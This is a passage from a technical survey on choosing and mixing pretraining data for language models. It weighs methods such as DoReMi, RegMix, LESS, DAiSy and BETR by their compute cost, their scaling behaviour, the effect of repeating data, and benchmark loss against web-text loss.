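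Larger proxy models didn't help either. Weights from a 1B proxy gave a worse 8B model than weights from the 280M proxy. When the proxy models were the same size as the final model, the final run reached the baseline's accuracy four times faster on average, but the two runs used to find the weights had already taken twice the compute of standard training.

### Searching with fewer runs, or with hundreds of tiny ones

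Online data mixing adjusts the proportions during training, so it needs no extra runs. Albalak, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training*, use a multi-armed bandit algorithm that samples a source, trains on a batch from it, and records the loss as the reward. It then samples sources with high recent rewards more often, while a minimum probability keeps every source in use. These updates added 0.000007% to training time. A 1B model trained on 50 billion tokens matched the final perplexity of a model trained with the Pile's default weights in 30% fewer steps, and of a model trained with DoReMi's weights in 19% fewer.

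That score is an unweighted average over the 22 sources, so it favours any method that moves towards equal proportions, as this one did. The method scored 28.4% on MMLU, against 27.5% for the default weights and 25% for guessing. *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing* (2024), whose method uses gradients to adjust the weights during the run, also reports a small gain on MMLU, from 26.1% to about 27% at 750 million parameters.

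Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, need one extra run. Their proxy has 82 million parameters and trains for 10,000 steps. The method applies the first-order utility score to whole sources, giving source $j$ the score

$$W_j = \Big\langle \nabla \ell_j,\; \sum_i \nabla \ell_i \Big\rangle ,$$

which is high when training on $j$ also lowers the loss on the other sources. It raises the weights of high-scoring sources and averages over the run, as DoReMi does. A 684M model trained with the result had an average perplexity of 15.8, against 16.5 with equal proportions. DoReMi's weights gave 17.2 when its small models also trained for 10,000 steps, which is worse than equal proportions. With 50,000 steps they gave 16.1, for ten times the FLOPs of DoGE's search.

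*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trains 512 models with a million parameters each, using a different random mixture of a billion tokens for each model. A regression fitted to the results predicts a mixture's loss on Pile-CC, and the large model trains on the average of the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss. The method assumes that mixtures that rank high for tiny models also rank high for large ones. In a check on 64 new mixtures, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual ranking for 1B-parameter models.

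*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) introduces UtiliMax, which trains a separate model on each of 17 data sources and tests each model on benchmark questions. It then gives more weight to the more useful sources, but penalises concentrating on a few of them and limits how often any source repeats.

### What the search runs cost

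The search takes $N$ runs of $P_s$ parameters and $T_s$ tokens, and the final run has $P$ parameters and $T$ tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the overhead is

$$\frac{N\,P_s\,T_s}{P\,T}.$$

The table applies this to a small final run (1 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens) and a large one (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens).

| Method | Search runs | Share of the 1B run | Share of the 70B run |
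|---|---|---|---|
| Online data mixing | none | about 0% | about 0% |
| DoGE | 1 of 82M, 0.66 billion tokens | below 1% | below 0.001% |
| RegMix | 512 of 1M, 1 billion tokens each | 2%, or about 20% with output layers | below 0.01% |
| DoReMi | 2 of 280M, as many tokens as the final run | 56% | 0.8% |
| UtiliMax | 17 of $6\times10^{19}$ FLOPs each | 680% | 0.2% |

RegMix has two compute figures because Liu and colleagues count only the parameters outside the embeddings, which leaves out the output layer. The proxies need the same vocabulary as the large model, usually tens of thousands of tokens, and the output layer multiplies by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry at every position. A two-layer proxy with a million parameters outside the embeddings is about 200 numbers wide, so with 50,000 entries its output layer has around 10 million weights and takes about ten times the compute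 of the rest of the model. Liu and colleagues found that proxies gained little from training beyond about 0.25 billion tokens, so a developer could avoid most of the extra compute by stopping them earlier.

For a 70B model, nearly any real improvement would save more compute than the search uses. To save compute overall on a 1B model, DoReMi's weights need a token multiplier above 1.56, and UtiliMax would need one near 8 in a single run.

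### Do the learned weights beat the free ones?

*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods of searching for data proportions against equal proportions on six combinations of sources, from pairs such as GitHub and web text to a full seven-source corpus. The searches could use up to ten extra runs, each as long as the final one. No method beat equal proportions on all six combinations. DoReMi beat them on three but trailed by 6.9 points of perplexity in its worst result, and DoGE beat them on one. When each search could use only half the steps of one final run, the proportions it found did worse than equal proportions in 19 of 30 cases, including all five on the full corpus.

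They trace the failures to how each method estimates the effect of one source on another. Each online method in effect assumes

$$L_i^{t+1} = L_i^{t} - \sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j ,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on source $i$, $p_j$ is the share of training on source $j$, and $A_{ij}$ measures how much source $j$ helps with source $i$. Equations of this form fitted real training runs well, but the methods filled in $A$ badly. DoReMi, for example, sets every entry with $i \neq j$ to zero, as if reading Wikipedia taught a model nothing about books. Aioli instead measures $A$ during the main run, by training briefly on each source in turn and recording how the losses move. It beat equal proportions on all six combinations without extra runs.

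Aioli lowered perplexity on the full corpus only from 26.4 to 26.2, or about 0.01 in loss. If loss falls by 0.07 per doubling of compute, that is worth about 10% more training, and probably less for a small model, whose loss falls faster. Aioli's repeated loss measurements offset some of that gain. The experiments were also very short. The longest trained a 160M model on 0.66 billion tokens, about four per parameter, and DoGE's experiments suggest that DoReMi does badly in short searches. The score was again average perplexity over the sources, which favors equal proportions.

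The comparison by Held and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They re-implemented nine baselines on Dolma, a corpus of 2.1 trillion tokens, and trained separate models at six budgets, the largest with 4.1 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens. Every model finished its own learning-rate schedule, and they scored each one by its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The best baseline was UniMax, which needs only the size of each source. It minimises $\sum_i w_i^2$, which makes the weights as equal as possible, subject to a cap on how often any source repeats. For example, an equal split of 100 billion tokens would take over 5 billion from each source. Wikipedia has only 3.7 billion, so with a cap of one pass the larger sources make up the shortfall. UniMax beat DoReMi, online data mixing and a hand-tuned mixture, both when text was plentiful and when sources had to repeat. Held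 and colleagues were promoting their own method and had no stake in UniMax.

RegMix beat the Pile's default weights, but so did training only on Pile-CC, a rule even simpler than UniMax. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with six times as many tokens and added ByDoRe, a method that learns a probability distribution over mixtures. Both teams trained 1B models on the Pile, and the table gives average accuracy over 14 tasks for Liu and colleagues and 13 for Yuan and colleagues.

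| Weights | 25 billion tokens (Liu and colleagues) | 150 billion tokens (Yuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Pile defaults | 45.1% | 45.8% |
| Pile-CC only | 46.8% | 47.8% |
| DoReMi | 46.8% | 47.9% |
| RegMix | 47.3% | 48.2% |
| ByDoRe | not tested | 48.5% |

DoReMi does no better than web text alone, and RegMix, which puts 87% of its weight on Pile-CC, beats web text alone by 0.4 to 0.5 points. In a second evaluation with five repeats, Liu and colleagues found a gap of 0.3 points between RegMix and Pile-CC only, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3. Most of the benefit the searches found on the Pile therefore comes from using more web text. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models to learn how closely Pile-CC tracks the benchmarks, but others can use that result without repeating the training. It helps little, though, when a corpus is already mostly web pages. *Organize the Web* (2025)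 gets around this by splitting web text by topic and format and running RegMix on the parts, which improved scores on the benchmarks it targeted.

### Weights that don't survive the move to a larger run

Searching for weights adds little compute only if the search runs are small and short, and the best weights for those runs may not be the best for the final one. Yuan and colleagues plotted the losses of individual sources and found that their ranking at small data scales reversed with ten times the data. In a second test, restricted to GitHub code and the Enron company's emails, RegMix's average fell to 33.2%, compared with 37.7% for the hand-set weights. DoReMi and ByDoRe scored slightly higher than the hand-set weights, at 38.2% and 38.4%.

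Part of the problem is that a small, high-quality source that a short run reads once may repeat dozens of times in a long run. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed a small high-quality source with web text for a 1.17B model. A short run with a sixteenth of the final tokens missed the best proportion for WikiText by 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. Shrinking the small source so that it repeated as often as it would in the final run cut the error to 0.10. Without that correction, similar accuracy required runs of several lengths, which used between 19% and 94% of the final token budget. This overhead grows with the final run, so it doesn't become negligible for larger models.

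More sources make the regression harder too. *LinMix* (2026) trained 512 proxies of 100 million parameters for each way of choosing the trial mixtures. With 40 sources, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings on three benchmarks was at most 0.68 when the regression used random mixtures like RegMix's, and at least 0.94 when it used mixtures from the corners of the range. *Olmix* (2026), the recipe behind the open Olmo 3 models, uses proxies of at least 15 million parameters, sets the number of runs in proportion to the number of sources, and penalizes mixtures that stray from the natural proportions. In *RegMix-D*, however, proxies of 1 million and 120 million parameters led to nearly the same final accuracy, and the method beat RegMix with a quarter of the proxy compute. Those experiments used the Pile, where favouring web text already gets most of the gain, so it may be an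 unusually easy case.

Changing the corpus, the target or even the tokenizer can also require a new search. Luo and colleagues give changes to the corpus or target as reasons to recheck DoReMi's weights. Albalak and colleagues found a problem with the tokenizer when they trained a model with a 50,000-entry vocabulary on the published weights, which had been calculated with a 256,000-entry tokenizer. Test perplexity was 0.7% worse than with the Pile's defaults, but 2.6% better than the defaults when the weights were recalculated for the smaller vocabulary.

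### Equal total compute

None of these comparisons gives the standard run extra compute equal to what the search used. Xie and colleagues train the final models on equal numbers of tokens, Liu and colleagues list the search FLOPs beside the scores, and Chen and colleagues limit the search but don't lengthen the equal-proportions run to match. The results of Held and colleagues still settle the comparison between DoReMi and UniMax. DoReMi did worse at equal training compute, and UniMax needs no search, so counting DoReMi's search would only widen the gap.

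UtiliMax did better than UniMax in the same experiments, and Held and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 10.6 times over the hand-tuned mixture at their largest budget, $3\times10^{21}$ FLOPs. Matching that mixture's performance would take about $2.8\times10^{20}$ FLOPs of training, but the 17 search runs take another $1.0\times10^{21}$, so the net compute multiplier is at most 2.3. They also tried replacing the search runs with a language model that reads samples of each source and rates their usefulness. That took about $3\times10^{17}$ FLOPs and gave similar results, so nearly all of the speed-up would remain after counting the compute used for selection. The saving over UniMax is probably much smaller, since UniMax had already beaten the hand-tuned mixture with no extra compute.

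## Does selection pay better for larger models, reused scores or scarce data?

Most of the compute accounting so far covers a single run of a small model with more text available than it could use. Developers of large models, by contrast, can score text with a model much smaller than the one they are training and reuse the scores in many runs. Both reduce the compute needed for selection relative to training. But a long run can also use up the best text, and strict selection then means training on the same text again.

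### A small model scoring for a large one

The fullest evidence on model size comes from fine-tuning. Yin and Rush fine-tuned more than 600 Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on a pool of about 100 million tokens of instructions and answers. Each run made one pass over a share of the pool, from 2.5% to 100%. They chose that share in six ways: at random, by BM25 word matching, by similarity under a small embedding model, by two rules that rank text by perplexity, and by the gradient scores of LESS. They targeted each selection at one of three benchmarks, MMLU, BBH (hard reasoning problems) or IFEval (instruction following). A 7B model always computed the perplexity and gradient scores, even when the model in training was larger.

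When Yin and Rush counted only training toward the compute budget, LESS gave the best models and perplexity the next best. When they counted selection too, BM25 and embeddings, which need less compute, clearly beat both at 7B. BM25 and embeddings still led at 13B, although perplexity overtook embeddings on MMLU once the runs used more than 5% of the pool. Perplexity and LESS first took the lead at 70B, again when the runs used more than about 5% of the pool.

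The FLOP counts explain most of this. The table shows the compute needed to score the whole pool and train on the best tenth, as a percentage of the compute needed to train on all of it.

| Model in training | BM25 | Perplexity | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 10% | 43% | 186% |
| 13B | 10% | 27% | 104% |
| 70B | 10% | 13% | 26% |

At 7B and 13B, picking a tenth of the pool with LESS takes more compute than training on the whole pool, so gradient-based selection can't beat full training at equal compute, however good the scores are. At 70B, computing the same scores adds only 16% of the compute of a full training pass. At equal total compute, training on the tenth of the pool picked by LESS beat training on about a quarter picked by BM25.

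To find where the balance tips, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to each method's results:

$$P(C) = P_0 + (P_{\max} - P_0)\left(1 - e^{-\kappa\, C / C_{\text{pool}}}\right),$$

where $C$ is the compute for selection and training together, $C_{\text{pool}}$ is the compute for training on the whole pool, $P_0$ is the score before fine-tuning, $P_{\max}$ is a ceiling, and $\kappa$ measures how quickly the method turns compute into performance. They took the curves from the 7B and 13B runs and lowered the scoring compute until each curve reached the frontier, meaning the best score that any method achieved at that budget. Perplexity got there when the trained model was about 5 times as large as the scoring model, or around 35B. Gradients got there at about 10 times, or 70B. The 70B runs agree with the second figure, but Yin and Rush trained nothing between 13B and 70B. The true threshold for gradients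 could therefore be lower, and the factor of 5 has no direct test.

### What carries over to pretraining

In pretraining too, selection adds relatively less compute as the trained model grows, provided the scorer stays the same size. If the trained model has $r$ times as many parameters as the scorer, scoring a token by its loss takes $s = 1/(3r)$ times the compute of training on it. With ten candidates per trained token, total compute per trained token therefore falls from 4.3 times that of standard training at $r = 1$ to 1.7 times at $r = 5$. The length of the run doesn't change these ratios, because a longer run needs proportionately more candidates. A classifier like the one behind FineWeb-Edu, which adds about 80% to the compute of a 1B run when it keeps a tenth of the text, would add about 1% at 70B. The share of FLOPs that MATES spends on selection also falls as the model grows. OPUS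 does not benefit in this way, because it scores with the model being trained, so $r$ stays at 1.

The thresholds of 5 and 10 do not carry over to pretraining, because they depend on how useful the scores were in that experiment. The models had already learned the language and were adapting to one known task, so a few relevant examples could replace many random ones. The pool was also small enough to train on in full, which limited how much compute a selector could usefully use. Pretraining has no such limit, but its targets are vaguer and its token multipliers are often modest. Suppose a method has the multiplier of 1.3 to 1.6 estimated for OPUS and scores two candidates per trained token. Computing gradient scores with a model a tenth the size would bring total compute per trained token to about 1.2 times that of standard training, so selection would save compute if the small model's gradients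 picked text as well as the large model's. No pretraining experiment described here has tested that at 70B.

Gu and colleagues fitted scaling curves to their runs with PDS, which used models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, and extended them to the sizes of well-known models. For 6.7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 2.942 with standard training and 2.896 with PDS. For 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it is 2.851 against 2.838. Although the lead shrinks, the forecast implies that standard training would need about six times the compute to match PDS at the larger size, because going from a 70B model on 2 trillion tokens to the 405B model lowers the standard loss by only 0.026 for 43 times the compute. I would not rely on the sixfold figure, which mostly reflects how close the fitted curve is to its floor. PDS kept 40% of its candidates, so the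 largest run would also need a pool of some 37 trillion tokens.

### Sharing one set of scores

Scoring compute falls relative to training compute when more runs share the scores, and doubling the number of runs lowers it as much as doubling the size of the trained model. Yin and Rush's gradient results support this. On MMLU with a 7B model, LESS reached the frontier when 10 tasks shared its scores and passed it at 20. With a 13B model, it reached the frontier at 5 tasks and passed it at 10. For both models, each task's share of the scoring compute was 18% to 19% of a full training pass over the pool when LESS reached the frontier, and about 9% when it passed it. For the single 70B run, the figure was 16%. On IFEval, LESS reached the frontier with fewer tasks, 5 at 7B and 2 at 13B.

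Sharing worked because the pool's gradients need to be computed only once. Each new task adds only the gradient of its own target examples and a comparison that takes under a minute. Pretraining offers fewer chances to reuse gradients because they become outdated as the model changes. Luo and colleagues cite a test from a method called Refreshing Less, in which the stored gradients were only 40 training steps old. The old and new rankings had a correlation of at least 0.95, but the top tenth under the old scores missed 10% to 22% of the examples that fresh scores would have picked. A pretraining run lasts hundreds of thousands of steps, so quality scores and embeddings suit reuse far better than gradients do.

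A developer can also spread the scoring compute over more text within a single run. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) selected from a pool of 5.8 million instruction examples. Earlier work had mostly used 100,000 to 200,000. The paper's best method, RDS+, runs each example through the model to be fine-tuned, averages the model's internal activations, and picks the examples closest to a few dozen or a few hundred sample questions. With 10,000 examples selected for each of seven tasks, RDS+ averaged 50.5 points, against 41.1 for a random draw balanced across sources.

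That comparison leaves out the compute used for scoring. A forward pass takes a third of the compute of training, and each selected example trains for two epochs. If examples have similar lengths, scoring the pool therefore took roughly 100 times as much compute as training on the 10,000 selected examples. The ratio falls to about 3 at 326,000 selected examples and to 0.4 at 2.5 million. Luo and colleagues put the break-even point at about 326,000. The same total compute could have trained a model on about 1.3 million random examples, so each selected example was worth about four random ones at that point. Beyond it, Ivison and colleagues report an average lead of two points over random selection with less compute.

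A larger pool did not help every selector. Going from 200,000 to 5.8 million candidates, with the number selected held at 10,000, raised RDS+ by four points but lowered both perplexity rules, a loss-ratio score, and one of the two embedding models. A bigger pool contains more outliers, and a score that wrongly rates them highly will select them. Ivison and colleagues ran each selector only once, but the drop for the rule that picks the highest-loss examples, from 34.2 to 30.4, is large, and that rule was already well below random selection.

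### The best filter depends on the length of the run

So far the selected text has only had to be better than random text. In a long run there also has to be enough of it. Suppose a pool holds $U$ tokens and a filter keeps a fraction $f$, each token of which is worth $M$ random ones. Suppose too that text stays useful for $e$ passes and teaches nothing afterwards. The filtered set can then never be worth more than $M e f U$ random tokens, while the whole pool is worth up to $eU$. Standard training overtakes the filter once the run is longer than

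$$T^{*} = M\, e\, f\, U,$$

unless $M$ exceeds $1/f$, in which case the filter always wins. With a pool of 100 billion tokens, a filter that keeps a tenth, $M = 3$ and $e = 4$, the crossing comes at 120 billion tokens. A developer with 20 billion tokens of training should filter hard, and one with 300 billion should filter less or not at all. Real text loses its value gradually, so the crossing is a matter of degree.

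*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) makes this argument for models that match images with captions. Most filters rank the examples and keep those above a threshold, which their designers choose without regard to the training compute. The paper instead fits separate scaling curves to slices of web data of different quality and uses them to estimate the accuracy of a model trained on any mixture of slices, so a developer can pick the mixture for a given budget. In these experiments, models with large training budgets did better with looser filters. As Yin and Rush point out, the analysis leaves out the compute used for selection, so it doesn't show whether finding the better data was worthwhile.

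*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) goes further and makes the compute budget an input to the selector. Its method, CADS, has two nested loops. The inner loop trains a model on the current selection for as long as the budget allows, and the outer loop changes the selection according to how well that model does. Implemented directly, this would require a full training run for every change, plus second derivatives of the loss. CADS avoids the second derivatives by treating the selection as a set of probabilities, and it adds the inner loop to the outer one as a penalty. The search still requires some training, which should count toward the same budget. For a large pretraining run, a threshold chosen from fitted curves seems likely to give most of the benefit with less compute.

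### Repeating filtered text

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) tested the trade-off on web text by comparing the DCLM corpus with RefinedWeb, a more loosely filtered corpus that contains DCLM and is about ten times its size. Each model trained on the same number of tokens, either in one pass over RefinedWeb text or in several passes over a smaller amount of DCLM text. The extra filter used for DCLM is a word classifier that takes almost no compute, so the comparison is very nearly equal-compute.

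Ten passes over the DCLM text beat one pass over RefinedWeb at every budget tested, across several orders of magnitude. Training on repeated text needed one change to the recipe, stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero at every step and makes it harder for the model to memorise. The table gives the average score over 22 tasks for a 12.6B model trained on 252 billion tokens.

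| Passes over the DCLM text | Default weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

With the default weight decay, ten passes do 0.061 worse than one pass over fresh DCLM text. Doubling the weight decay reduces the gap to 0.027. An experimenter who kept the default would have blamed the filter for the part of the gap that the training settings caused.

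A larger model trained on the same number of tokens tolerated fewer repeats, and when there were too few distinct tokens, repeated DCLM text did worse than a single pass over RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, heavily repeated DCLM text will also do worse than RefinedWeb text repeated a couple of times. Their longest runs stop at $T = U$, one pass over the looser corpus, before the crossing.

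Scarcity also changed the best way to select data within DCLM. When Fang and colleagues needed 138 billion tokens for a 7B model and could draw on all 3.8 trillion, taking the highest-ranked documents once each worked best, scoring 46.1 compared with 44.4 for a random draw. When they could draw on only 280 billion, the best rule allowed several copies of the top documents and fewer of the rest. Their ranking used only the classifier score and the number of duplicates each document had before cleaning, so the gain took almost no extra compute.

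### When no filter wins

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) set out to train models past the point where filtering stops helping. They drew 670 million random tokens from unfiltered Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, using filters that ranged from a stop-word rule that keeps half the text to the full DCLM pipeline, which keeps 2.1%. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for many passes, with a separate learning-rate schedule for every run, and averaged the loss on three kinds of held-out text. At low compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. With models of 330 million parameters or more and enough steps, it beat all five filtered versions. With the 15M model, it still trailed most of the filtered versions after 100 billion tokens of training.

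The point at which unfiltered text overtakes filtered text depends on both model size and pool size. For a 1B model, unfiltered text overtook the best result from RefinedWeb's rules after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. For an 80M model, it did so on the smallest pool but not on the largest. The formula for $T^{*}$ does not capture this because it holds $e$ fixed, whereas a model that is large for its data exhausts a small filtered set sooner.

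Mohri and colleagues also tested the effect of junk text by shuffling the words within additional web documents and mixing these into the pool. A 330M model eventually did better with most of these mixtures than with the original pool alone, presumably because a shuffled page still shows which words occur together. Their explanation is that a large model has enough capacity to keep bad text separate from good text and a small one does not. This reasoning would not apply to text that is wrong but looks right, though they found little of it in a small sample of pages.

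Mohri and colleagues extend two fitted curves to the 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl and estimate that unfiltered text would start to beat text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules at about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, some 2,000 times the $5 \times 10^{26}$ they cite for frontier pretraining. The estimate could be far off, because it extrapolates from a 10-billion-token pool to one 24,000 times larger, and small random samples contain few of the duplicates that are common in the whole crawl. Still, filtering looks safe at today's compute budgets for general English web text.

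Better recipes for repetition will also move the crossing. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models on a billion tokens of DCLM text for many passes to find when more passes stopped helping. Smaller batches, whose noisier gradients make memorising harder, moved that point from pass 8 to pass 20 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from pass 40 to pass 112 for a 153-million-parameter model. Cutting the documents into new sequences on every pass and applying weight decay to the table of word vectors moved it further, to pass 32 for the larger model and pass 240 for the smaller one. With all these changes, the larger model's held-out loss fell from 3.124 to 2.946.

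A larger $e$ keeps a small selected set useful for longer, so tests of filters with a conventional recipe probably understate how well the filters work. A larger $e$ also keeps an unfiltered pool useful for longer, though Min did not train on one. Small batches also need many more sequential steps. Min extrapolates that a 70B model trained on 10 trillion distinct tokens could take over 20 years to reach its best point, so a real run would have to stop well short of it.

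### Selecting from a small pool

Scarce data affects online selectors differently, because they choose afresh at each step and can choose the same documents repeatedly. Fan and Jaggi tested DAiSy on a 10-billion-token subset of FineWeb, with 33.6 billion training tokens and 16 candidates for every document kept. Standard training goes through this subset 3.36 times, and at 124M parameters it did as well as on the full corpus. With its best settings, DAiSy lowered the loss on benchmark questions to 3.325, about 0.20 below standard training, which was a smaller improvement than the 0.36 it achieved on the full corpus.

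On the small pool, DAiSy worked best with a much shorter memory than usual. With its usual long memory, the scorer kept favoring documents that the model had already learned, and the model began to overfit at around 20 billion tokens. Cutting the half-life of a label from about 2,800 training steps to about 26 (a decay factor of 0.9) fixed this. The model then trained on only 43% of the pool. With almost no memory, the scorer covered more of the pool but scored documents less accurately. The similarity baseline's scores never change, so it could not recover, and it ended at 3.426, worse than its result before the halfway point.

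Fan and Jaggi then tried four penalties against repetition. Penalising documents according to how often they had been used spread training over 79% of the pool and improved general web loss, but benchmark loss rose to 3.352. The penalty that worked best lowers the score of a document whose gradient resembles the optimizer's running average of recent gradients, a sign that the model has just been learning the same thing. It brought benchmark loss to 3.305 and added no meaningful compute.

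Scarce data helps DAiSy in one way, because a small pool takes little compute to embed. At the rates estimated earlier, embedding 10 billion tokens takes one or two GPU-hours. On the line between the two standard runs, a standard model would need about 81 GPU-hours to reach 3.325, while DAiSy would need about 36, including embedding. That gives a net compute multiplier of 2.2, assuming that repeating the data would not have hurt the larger standard model. The same calculation on the full corpus gives 5.6 before counting embedding.

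Static selection still helps when the pool is small, if it isn't too strict. Gu and colleagues limited PDS to a pool of 50 billion tokens and trained on 50 billion in every case, so keeping a half, a quarter or an eighth meant 2, 4 or 8 passes. Keeping a quarter gave the lowest held-out loss. They extrapolate that standard training would have needed another 42 billion fresh tokens to match it, hence their claim of a 1.8-fold data saving. If selection takes about a ninth of the training compute, as it did for their 1.7B model, the net compute multiplier is about 1.6. That is close to the figure for PDS with a large pool, so four passes reduced the method's advantage only slightly.

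Scarcity is a more immediate problem outside English. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on Portuguese web text. One version trained on 100 billion tokens. A second made two passes over the 10 billion tokens that a classifier had rated as educational or scientific, and a control trained on 20 billion random tokens. They repeated the comparison with a 1.1B model. The scores are normalised and averaged over more than 40 Portuguese tasks.

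| Training text | 7B model | 1.1B model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion random tokens | 32.9 | 13.0 |
| 100 billion random tokens | 34.6 | 14.4 |
| 10 billion filtered tokens, twice | 37.6 | 13.7 |

At 7B, the model trained on filtered text beat one trained on five times as much random text, so the token multiplier is above 5. Almeida and colleagues do not count the compute used by the classifier. If the classifier was about the size of BERT, scoring the corpus would add about 3% to the training compute at 7B and about 20% at 1.1B. Matching the 1.1B model's filtered score would take roughly 44 billion random tokens, while scoring the corpus and training on the filtered text would use as much compute as training on 24 billion tokens. Selection would therefore still save compute at 1.1B, but this estimate depends on a 0.7-point lead between single runs.

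Almeida and colleagues suggest that a larger model can benefit more from good text, and Mohri and colleagues found that larger models also benefit more from bad text. The two results are compatible because the studies had different amounts of data. Almeida's two Portuguese models did not run short of fresh text in two passes over 10 billion tokens, whereas Mohri's filtered sets, drawn from a 670-million-token pool, held 14 to 340 million tokens and ran out almost immediately.

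## Does selected data make a better model or only a better benchmark score?

Most of the savings estimated so far were measured on benchmark questions. When researchers measure how well a model predicts held-out text from the training corpus, the savings usually disappear, though the method of Bal and colleagues is an exception. Kaddour and colleagues found that two selectors did worse than standard training on web text. In Fan and Jaggi's English experiments, no selector or filter gave a lower loss on FineWeb than standard training, and only MATES tied it.

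Random sampling has a built-in advantage on this test. Let $p$ be the distribution of text in the corpus and $q$ the distribution that a selector leaves for training. A model that learned $q$ perfectly would have an average loss on corpus text of

$$H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

$H(p)$ is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. The KL divergence measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the selector leaves the corpus in its original proportions. Selection can therefore lower loss on the corpus only by helping the model learn faster, for example by skipping near-copies. On a target set with distribution $r$, the loss is $H(r) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,q)$, which selection lowers whenever $q$ is closer to $r$ than $p$ is. A selector aimed at a target will normally lower loss on the target set and raise it on the corpus.

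### One run, two verdicts

Fan and Jaggi measured both losses in the same runs. The table gives the change from standard training, where negative values are improvements.

| Training text | Benchmark loss, 124M | Web loss, 124M | Benchmark loss, 720M | Web loss, 720M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAiSy, λ = 4 | −0.222 | +0.114 | −0.214 | +0.118 |
| DAiSy, λ = 16 | −0.361 | +0.276 | −0.319 | +0.285 |
| DAiSy, λ = 64 | −0.480 | +0.391 | −0.399 | +0.399 |
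| FineWeb-Edu | −0.244 | +0.206 | −0.233 | +0.224 |

DAiSy selected data here to improve results on the five benchmarks. Stricter selection improved those results more but also hurt performance on ordinary web pages more. A loss increase of 0.391 makes each token of ordinary web text about a third less probable on average. FineWeb-Edu has a milder effect than DAiSy at $\lambda = 64$, but it raises loss on web text nearly twice as much as DAiSy at $\lambda = 4$ for about the same benchmark gain.

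The same run can beat standard training on benchmark loss and lose to it on web loss. At 720M and $\lambda = 4$, DAiSy used 123.5 GPU-hours, not counting embeddings. By the extrapolation used earlier, standard training would need about 360 GPU-hours to match its benchmark loss. Interpolation between the two standard runs gives about 67 GPU-hours to match its web loss. The net compute multiplier is therefore 2.9 on benchmark loss and 0.54 on web loss. At $\lambda = 64$, the 720M model predicts web pages worse than the 124M model trained on random text (a loss of 2.989 against 2.887), although the small model took less than a quarter of the GPU-hours.

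Some of that loss on web text is harmless. When Fan and Jaggi gave DAiSy a target of highly rated educational pages, it nearly eliminated two topic clusters they label search-engine spam and shop filler. Few developers want a model that predicts such text well. But accuracy on LAMBADA fell at the stricter settings, so the model lost some general ability too.

### A target that resembles the corpus

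If an online selector helped mainly by following what the model still has to learn, it should also speed up learning of ordinary text. Fan and Jaggi tested this with ordinary FineWeb pages as the target, a target that had brought no gain on the benchmarks. The selector kept every topic near its natural share. Loss on web text ended 0.013 to 0.033 higher than with standard training, and it rose with $\lambda$. Loss on educational pages was also about 0.04 to 0.05 higher.

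They treat these runs as a negative control. Differences this small could be noise in any one run, but all three runs at 124M did worse than the baseline. The result is consistent with the failure of RHO loss in language-model pretraining, because that method also takes its target from data that resembles the corpus. A better selector might still help, since DAiSy looks only one step ahead and ranks documents by a linear score. In these experiments, though, the gain came from a target that differed from the corpus.

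### Matching documents to benchmark questions

Researchers already aim at benchmarks when they try out filters and keep the ones that raise scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* makes that target explicit with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR:

1. Embed 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool, and more than 14,000 example questions from the benchmarks.
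2. For each question, rank all the sampled documents by similarity.
3. Score each document by the best rank that any question gives it.
4. Train a fastText classifier to separate the top tenth of documents from the rest, run it over the whole pool, and keep the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

The third step matters most. In tests with a 7B model and 140 billion tokens, scoring by best rank gave an average accuracy of 62.2%, against 58.2% for a score that rewards moderate relevance to many questions. Even the top-ranked pages had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the nearest question, so the selected pages are not copies of the questions. Using questions from the test sets instead of the training sets changed average accuracy by 0.1 points, so leaked answers probably explain little of the gain.

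BETR's multipliers don't rely on a baseline model that is too small for its budget. For each dataset, the team trained 53 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens. They then fitted, for each benchmark,

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, $L$ the loss on correct answers, and the other letters are fitted constants. A second, S-shaped curve converts that loss into accuracy. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOPs, so the fits predict the accuracy of a suitably sized model at any budget. The compute multiplier is the ratio of the budgets at which two datasets give the same accuracy, averaged over the range of accuracies.

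The table gives multipliers over the unfiltered pool, which is web text cleaned with RefinedWeb's rules. One version of BETR targeted the ten benchmarks used for testing, and the other targeted 39 others.

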